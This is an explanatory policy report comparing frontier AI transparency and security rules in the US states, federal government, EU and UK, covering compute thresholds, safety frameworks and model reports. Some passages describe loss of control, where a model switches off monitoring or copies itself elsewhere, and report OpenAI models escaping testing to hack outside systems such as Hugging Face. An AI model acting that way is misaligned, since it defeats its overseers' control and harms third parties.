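# Transparency and security rules for frontier AI models in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

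## Background: what governments want to know about frontier models, and which rules exist

Governments use laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements to find out what frontier AI models can do and to try to stop people from stealing or misusing them. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union regulates these models by law. In the United States, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, but a government institute tests models with their developers' consent.

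### How developers make a frontier model, and why outsiders know little about it

A model of this kind starts as billions or trillions of random numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds it text, computer code and other data, and the model predicts what comes next. A program measures how wrong each prediction was and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and by rewarding it for completing tasks correctly. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in all this training. The US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

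For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, one of the three state laws, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, can run it out of the developer's sight, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret and sell access over the internet.

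Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities from its weights with much confidence. Abilities such as skill in chemistry or breaking into computers emerge in training without being programmed in, and the developer finds them by testing. Outside researchers with paid accounts can test the model too, but usually only after release and with the developer's filters in place. Only the developer has the results from versions without those filters, the record of what went wrong during development, and a clear idea of how well it protects the weights. It may also have used the model inside the company long before selling it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), people have cited this practice, called internal deployment, as a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. The gap between what developers and outsiders know is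 narrower when the weights are public, since any well-equipped laboratory can then run its own tests.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside the company knew about the warnings long before the public did.

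New York's legislature gave much the same reason for acting. It acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, which are written policies for finding and reducing severe risks, without being legally required to. But it argued that disclosure should be mandatory and standardised because not every developer provides consistent and sufficient information. The legislature was making the case for its own bill, and a count of what companies had published would be stronger evidence. Still, it is hard to dispute that a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to leave out.

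### The harms the rules address

Four dangers recur across the three jurisdictions: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and theft of the model itself. US lawmakers group the first three under "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats New York's definition almost word for word.

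The worry about weapons is that a model could guide an untrained person through building one, as an expert would. Both states therefore count only expert-level assistance, and they exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook.

The cyber clause covers only a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a criminal write an attack tool seems to fall outside it, because the clause on expert assistance mentions only the four kinds of weapon. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before the US House of Representatives, would close that gap by also covering help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

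Loss of control means that a model evades the control of its developer or user. It might switch off the software that monitors it, or copy itself to a computer the developer does not run. The same state definition covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Theft of the weights is a different kind of danger from these routes to catastrophe. It gives the model, with all its other risks, to someone whom no regulator supervises and whose access the developer cannot cut off. To address this, New York requires the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against both outsiders and their own staff.

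The EU's AI Act covers a broader category, "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four such risks for every signatory to assess. Three match the American list, but the fourth, large-scale harmful manipulation of people, has no counterpart in the New York or Illinois definition. Developers also draw up their own lists. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names cyber offence, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment, and reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, which neither state's definition mentions.

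### Two aims: transparency and security

Transparency means that a company tells the public or a regulator what it knows. New York's law requires both. The biggest developers must post their safety framework online, along with a report on each new model. They must also send a state office a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

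Security also covers both the model and the nation. Developers must protect the model from thieves, foreign governments and disloyal employees. The nation needs protection because its hospitals, banks and power companies run software that a capable model could help attackers break into. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is mostly about protecting the nation. It directs federal agencies to harden their own systems, creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws, and aims to get defensive tools to bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

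Transparency and security can conflict. A full public account of how a company protects its model's weights would help someone trying to steal them, and a detailed report on a model's knowledge of pathogens might help someone trying to use them to harm people. State lawmakers therefore let developers redact sensitive passages, provided that they describe what they removed and why, as far as the security concern allows.

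Federal officials have been much more secretive. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their models. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the administration finished the framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. If the order's classified test of hacking ability were published, developers could train their models to it and attackers could learn from it. Secrecy is harder to defend for the procedure that companies are supposed to follow. Fortune found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models, or what submission would involve.

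### The government bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The newsletter Superintelligence lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have agreed to pre-release evaluations.

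The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the NSA led the group that designed the access framework. The text of the order, however, shares that work among the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, with the NSA acting for the War Department.

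The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It is the only one of the four bodies with statutory power to demand information from any developer selling such a model in the EU.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Like CAISI, it tests frontier models by agreement. Microsoft signed agreements with both on the same day, and according to the newsletter, the British one is broader in scope.

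The American states have given the work to existing agencies. California's emergency services office and Illinois's emergency management agency receive incident reports, while New York has placed a new office inside its Department of Financial Services.

### The instruments

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Status | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
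| EU | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force. Duties apply from 2 August 2025, Commission fines from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties where a model poses systemic risk |
| EU | Code of Practice | Voluntary. Published 10 July 2025 | Companies that sign it |
| US, federal | Executive Order 14409 | In force since 2 June 2026. Voluntary for developers | Federal agencies |
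| US, federal | White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) | Voluntary. Signed 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia |
| US, federal | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed. Introduced 23 July 2026 | Frontier developers, in three tiers by size |
| California | SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
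| New York | RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026. Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026. Takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in California |
| UK | Testing agreements with UK AISI | Voluntary. No frontier AI statute | Developers that have agreed to testing |

Of the three state laws, only California's is binding so far. New York's start date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's requirements take effect in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and comply with whistleblower protections starting on January 1, 2027. The requirements for a safety framework and an outside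 audit begin a year later.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and sees a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first view is more accurate on definitions, since New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and list of catastrophic harms. The duties differ more. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two do not. It also requires developers to renew disclosure statements every year, compared with every two years in New York.

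The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this. Its sponsors aimed one section at the three state laws and would bar states from imposing similar new duties on developers. If both chambers don't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Binding law, voluntary arrangements, and testing without a statute

A company that sells a frontier model in the EU has legal duties under the AI Act whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. If it does not sign, it must show in another way that it meets the Act, and the Commission can fine it if it does not. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

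Developers have no comparable duty under US federal rules. Executive Order 14409 binds federal agencies, and one clause bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Accord has no legal force; Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The binding American rules come from the states, over the administration's objections. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, presents a December 2025 order as protection against the cost of varying state laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the December order as an attempt to override those laws.

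Federal policy is not entirely voluntary. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, a step the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. The federal government can evidently take forceful action against individual models under its existing powers, even though no federal statute sets out in advance what a frontier developer must disclose or how it must protect its weights.

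Britain has done the most to build the capacity to test models, but it has no frontier AI law. UK AISI examines what developers agree to show it, and a company that refused access would not break any such law. In the EU, a company that refused to give the AI Office information would risk a fine.

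## Working out which models and developers are covered

Most of these rules first consider how much computation was used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and the proposed FRONTIER Act set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and then sort developers by size. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test of hacking ability, and the UK has no legal threshold.

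### Estimating training compute

For a language model, developers usually approximate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are words or fragments of words. The formula has a 6 because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. In many large models, each token passes through only part of the network, so N includes only the parameters used for a given token, which are called active. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for dense models, in which every parameter is active, so they use the total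 number of parameters.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if, in the developer's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The Commission wants developers to count all the computation that contributed to a model's abilities. That includes generating private training data, even if the developer later discards some of it. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100. Developers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. The much shorter American texts include the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and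 other significant modifications, but their definitions do not prescribe how to estimate the total.

### The EU: a presumption that developers can contest

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two layers. As a rule of thumb, the Commission puts a model in the first layer if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Some models that meet both criteria are still excluded, such as one that took 10^24 operations to train and only transcribes speech well. Companies in the first layer mainly have documentation and copyright duties. The second layer covers models with systemic risk, whose developers must also test for severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

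A model falls in the second layer if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers reserve their chips well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, they should notify the Commission then. If it is below, they have to keep tracking the total for as long as they develop the model.

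When it notifies the Commission, a developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and the most useful evidence is actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model trails the leading ones. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because it considers that such a model still poses the risks and that the safeguards are part of managing them. The developer must meet its full duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the developer, which must notify again if the facts change substantially.

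Under the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

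Under the guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the limit when retraining a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

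The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them will probably have to defend its interpretation to the Commission.

### The American tests: compute, then size

California's law defines two categories of developer, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the second category by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. All frontier developers have to publish basic facts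 about each model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones need a safety framework.

The definition also requires that the developer itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A company that uses modest computing power to fine-tune someone else's very large model therefore seems to fall outside the law. California has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule.

New York adopted California's thresholds by amendment. The version its legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amending bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) replaced that test with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations, including later training, and $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends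 the RAISE Act* confirms that the final amendment kept California's revenue threshold.

New York's law still has two provisions that California's lacks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState suggests that the location requirement could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to burden trade with other states. The requirement will probably exempt few commercial models, since most companies that sell access over the internet have customers in New York.

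The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same compute threshold and also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it measures developer size differently. A frontier developer is large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending total includes security and evaluation as well as training. A developer's tier can change on the first day of any month. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below, and very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body that assesses how they manage risk.

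The bill's spending test changes which developers count as large. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million in total would be a large developer under the bill but not in California or New York. A retailer with $20 billion in annual sales that trained a single frontier model for $300 million would be large in both states but only in the bill's lowest tier. A laboratory with no revenue would avoid the higher tiers everywhere, however much it spent.

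As published in the Federal Register, Executive Order 14409 bases coverage only on how a model performs on the NSA's classified cyber benchmark. It contains no figure for compute, revenue or spending, so a small company's efficient model could be covered. A much larger model would not be covered if it was poor at hacking, even if it could give expert help with a biological weapon.

In the UK, where testing is by agreement, a developer has nothing to calculate.

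### One developer, three models

A hypothetical company sells its models in the EU and across the United States. It trains Model A, which has 150 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, and Model B, which has 400 billion active parameters, on 60 trillion tokens. Model C takes 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, the long first stage of training, and then 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

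| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the American 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × (150 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| B | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (60 × 10^12) | 1.44 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The hardware method offers a check on Model A. One of the Commission's examples uses chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. Ten thousand such chips would take about six weeks to perform 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

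Model A exceeds only the EU threshold. Model C exceeds the US threshold by 10%, and only because both training stages count. An estimate with a 30% margin of error could put Model C on either side of that threshold. It would still exceed the EU threshold, because pretraining alone used nine times that amount of compute. In the United States, the company would have to decide whether to rely on a calculation for which the definitions give no method.

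The company earned $6 billion over the past 36 months, $4 billion of it last year, and spent $12 billion on AI development. Models B and C each make it a frontier developer, and last year's revenue makes it a large one in California and New York. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be very large, because it passes both the $5 billion revenue test and the $10 billion spending test. If its three-year revenue had been $4.9 billion, it would be in the middle tier and would not face the IVO's assessments. If it had trained only Model A, it would not be a frontier developer under any of the three American texts, regardless of its revenue.

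The EU has no such size tiers. The company would have to notify the Commission of all three models, and it could not work out its position under the executive order without asking the US government.

### How well compute tracks danger

Lawmakers use compute because more of it has generally produced more capable models, though the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy". It is practical because a company knows the figure roughly in advance and can prepare its tests and security while still planning the model. Compute also reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data, so it can rank models differently from a limit based on parameters alone. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with only 600 million parameters passed 10^23 operations because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another model was six times as large but fell short because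 its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

The most serious weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If, for illustration, the amount required halved every year, another company could match Model B with less than 10^26 operations after a little over six months, and with less than 10^25 in under four years. Models with the abilities that had worried lawmakers would then fall below both thresholds. California's legislature warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

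Cheaper training also means that more companies can afford 10^25 operations, so a fixed threshold covers models that are nowhere near the frontier. Model A may be one of them. If the leading companies were training well above 10^26, its developer could argue that 1.8 × 10^25 no longer produces one of the most advanced models. The argument would have a fair chance of succeeding, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and treats "high-impact capabilities" as a moving standard. The American threshold of 10^26 has no similar exemption for models that exceed it.

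Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gets around compute thresholds more directly. Suppose a rival uses Model B to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training data, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the data takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter per token, and training the smaller model takes another 9 × 10^23. The total is 4.9 × 10^24, about half the EU threshold, because the guidelines let the rival leave out the 1.44 × 10^26 operations used to train Model B. The new model might still be able to do much of what Model B can. If Model B's own developer had distilled it, the Commission might treat the result as the same model, since the guidelines count a provider's later development work as part of the original model's lifecycle.

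The original bill in the New York State Senate defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The amended definitions do not mention distillation. Removing it brought the law into line with California's, which was convenient for companies operating in both states, but it also removed a safeguard against one of the easier ways to avoid the threshold.

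Another gap is that no threshold counts computation used after training. A developer can often get better results from the same weights by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations could therefore outperform one trained with just over that number if it reasons for much longer. The thresholds do count the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length, as Model C shows, but that may be a small part of the total.

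The EU exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk. Once a model's weights are public, however, other people can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This typically takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so whoever does it will usually acquire no duties under the one-third rule, and the original developer can no longer do much about it.

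The rule also has an odd effect on larger changes. If the invented company published Model B's weights, another firm could use almost 4.8 × 10^25 operations to modify it before becoming responsible. That is nearly five times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. A firm that could not find out or estimate Model B's compute would face a limit of 3.3 × 10^24, about one-fourteenth as high. The Commission can correct such results, because it presents the one-third figure as indicative and the ultimate test is whether the model has changed significantly.

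### Revising the thresholds

Many of these objections would matter less if governments updated their thresholds promptly. The European Commission can update its threshold, and add benchmarks to the test, by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations. Under the statute, it should favour simple tests that companies can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because the leading companies seldom publish the necessary figures.

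The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others. One factor in that decision is progress in algorithms, which can justify raising the thresholds because ordinary models may cross them as training gets cheaper. But the same progress means that a dangerous model may need less compute, which would call for lower thresholds, and only Congress could lower them. The restriction protects companies against a regulator that keeps widening its reach. It still seems a mistake, because a threshold that is too high leaves a dangerous model outside the law, which is worse than the unnecessary paperwork a low one creates for some developers.

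### Testing what a model can do instead

Testing capabilities avoids several of these problems. The NSA's benchmark could identify a distilled model that was good at hacking, however little its training cost. If the testers let the model reason at length, they could also measure the effect of computation after training.

Test results come late, because nobody can test a model until its developer has at least partly trained it. By then the company may already be using it internally, or someone may have stolen the weights. A company that learns only then that its model is covered has missed the best time to tighten its security. Tests can also miss abilities that the testers did not look for, and the executive order's benchmark measures only one kind of danger.

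The EU's combination of the two approaches looks more sensible than either alone. Developers must notify the Commission of models that meet the compute threshold, and evidence about capabilities can then exempt a model or bring in one below the threshold. The Commission is still developing the capability assessment. Its Joint Research Centre ran a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to work out methods for categorising models (JRC, 2025). The system is weakest on small but dangerous models. A company that trains a new model with less than 10^25 operations does not have to notify anyone, so the Commission or its scientific panel would have to discover the danger.

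## Writing a safety framework and publishing information about each model

A developer of a covered model usually has to write two documents. The safety framework applies to the whole company and sets out how it looks for severe risks, how much danger it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that limit. The model report, which companies often publish as a "system card" or "model card", describes a single model's intended uses, test results and safeguards. California requires large developers to publish both documents but allows redactions. In the EU, companies that follow the Code of Practice send both in full to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

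### Frameworks under the American texts

The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) contains SB 53's rules on both documents. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights and its response to critical safety incidents. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

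The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about each. One developer could set its threshold for biological weapons at giving a novice useful help, another could set it at enabling a novice to finish a working weapon, and both frameworks would cover the required subjects. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before.

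New York copied California's list almost word for word but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject. The change may matter in practice, because an official can object that a page of generalities isn't detailed but would struggle to argue that it fails to describe an "approach". Much will depend on how officials read such phrases. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

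The FRONTIER Act would require a similar framework from large developers within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later. Its main addition is minimum requirements, which the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to issue within 180 days and review every year. The bill's own list is slightly weaker than California's. It covers the decision to use a model internally but omits California's item on managing the resulting risks, such as a model getting around oversight. The bill would also require developers to review "such mitigation" without first requiring them to describe any, which looks like a drafting error. The Under Secretary could probably fix both problems in the regulations.

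### Reports on individual models

Every frontier developer that releases a new model in California must publish a short report by the release date. The report must give a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took to follow their framework. New York will require the same.

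The risk summaries are the useful part, but the law doesn't specify how much a summary must contain. A company could write that its model stayed below the threshold for biological weapons without revealing how close it came.

Developers must also publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a model. Each large developer sets out in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial, so it has considerable control over when it must report. Under the U.S. House bill, the Under Secretary would set the criteria instead. The bill would also require reports to be machine-readable, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare models. A developer could postpone publication if it released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release. This would suit a model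 that goes first to a few government agencies.

### The EU's documents

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for all providers of general-purpose models in the EU. They must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption covers only the first two.

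Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, beginning with evaluation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into a framework, which must be "state-of-the-art", and a model report. In the framework, the company must divide each risk into tiers, justify them and describe the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The American texts don't require this forecast. The company must settle the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

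The EU requires much more in a model report than California does. The company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must provide all test results relevant to systemic risk, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can use those samples to check whether a model failed at a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions. The report also includes the system prompt, which is the model's standing instructions, and an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Companies must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

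Signatories have to give the public far less information. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive material from them. They don't have to publish anything about a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed under the Code's criteria. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code even if one published a long report and the other published nothing.

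### Training data

The training-data summary is the only one of these documents that the AI Act always requires providers to publish. Providers must use the Commission's template, even if their models are open-source. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they describe the types of data and their approximate size, list the large public datasets, and disclose whether they trained on data from their own users. For material scraped from the web, they name their crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domains. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A provider that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

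The Commission designed the template mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data. A large newspaper can check whether its website is on the list, but the owner of a small blog outside the top 10% may not be able to tell whether the blog was used. The summary also helps little in judging catastrophic risk, because a list of domains doesn't show whether the developer removed hazardous biology papers before training. Some providers published summaries before the Commission could fine them for not doing so. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), published in March, applied a quality framework to these summaries.

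California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, and the first documents published under it were often vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published documents. Google's brief statement covered all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube to Gemini, and acknowledged that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material. A novelist couldn't tell from it whether Google had used a particular book, or for which model. The paper concludes that a law can produce disclosures without achieving the transparency it aimed for. It also quotes the opposite worry that detailed disclosure would provide a "roadmap" to how companies like xAI train their models. The EU's template is better at preventing vague disclosures because it requires providers to list domains, so a general paragraph isn't enough to comply.

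### Telling the regulator or telling the public

The table compares the rules for the largest developers.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, and New York from 2027 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary | The framework and model report, with redactions | The framework and model report, with redactions |
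| What the regulator gets in addition | Both documents in full | Summaries of risk from internal use | Unredacted copies, and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Grounds for withholding text from the public | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
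| Who holds the full text | The company and the AI Office | The company, for five years | The company, for at least five years, and the Under Secretary |

Confidential disclosure gives the regulator detail that no company would publish. For example, a biologist at the AI Office can read the answers a model gave about a pathogen. But everyone else depends on the AI Office to read the reports, understand them and act. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried about this. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and hire technical experts much faster. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

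Even the AI Office may not receive a complete model report, because companies can redact reports if national security laws require it. An American developer might therefore have to leave out test results that the US government had classified.

When a framework is public, outsiders can compare it with what the company does. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. This is an accusation by a campaign group, not a finding by the state. If OpenAI had made the same commitment only in a confidential framework sent to the EU's AI Office, nobody outside the company and that office could have noticed that a document was missing.

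When disclosures are public, companies write for rivals, attackers and lawyers as well as for citizens, so they have good reasons to be general and to redact. California allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, and companies must justify them. But they don't have to send the state the full text. Unless an official asks for it, nobody outside the company can tell whether a redaction protects a security measure or hides an embarrassing result.

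The FRONTIER Act would sensibly address this by requiring developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. Other parts of its redaction rule are looser. The bill doesn't use the word "necessary", and a company could redact text to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework mostly describes how a company prevents risks, so that could cover almost any page. The Under Secretary could set standards for justifying redactions, and would probably need to.

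The UK does not require developers to write a safety framework or publish information about each model. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers security. People in the UK can still read what developers publish to comply with California law.

### Models that a company uses only internally

The American model reports are due when a developer deploys a model, which New York defines as making it available to a third party. Giving it to outside testers doesn't count as deployment. A company could therefore use a powerful model for a year to write its software and do its research without publishing a report on it.

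A report that is due only on release comes too late to warn about a model that causes harm during testing. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed.

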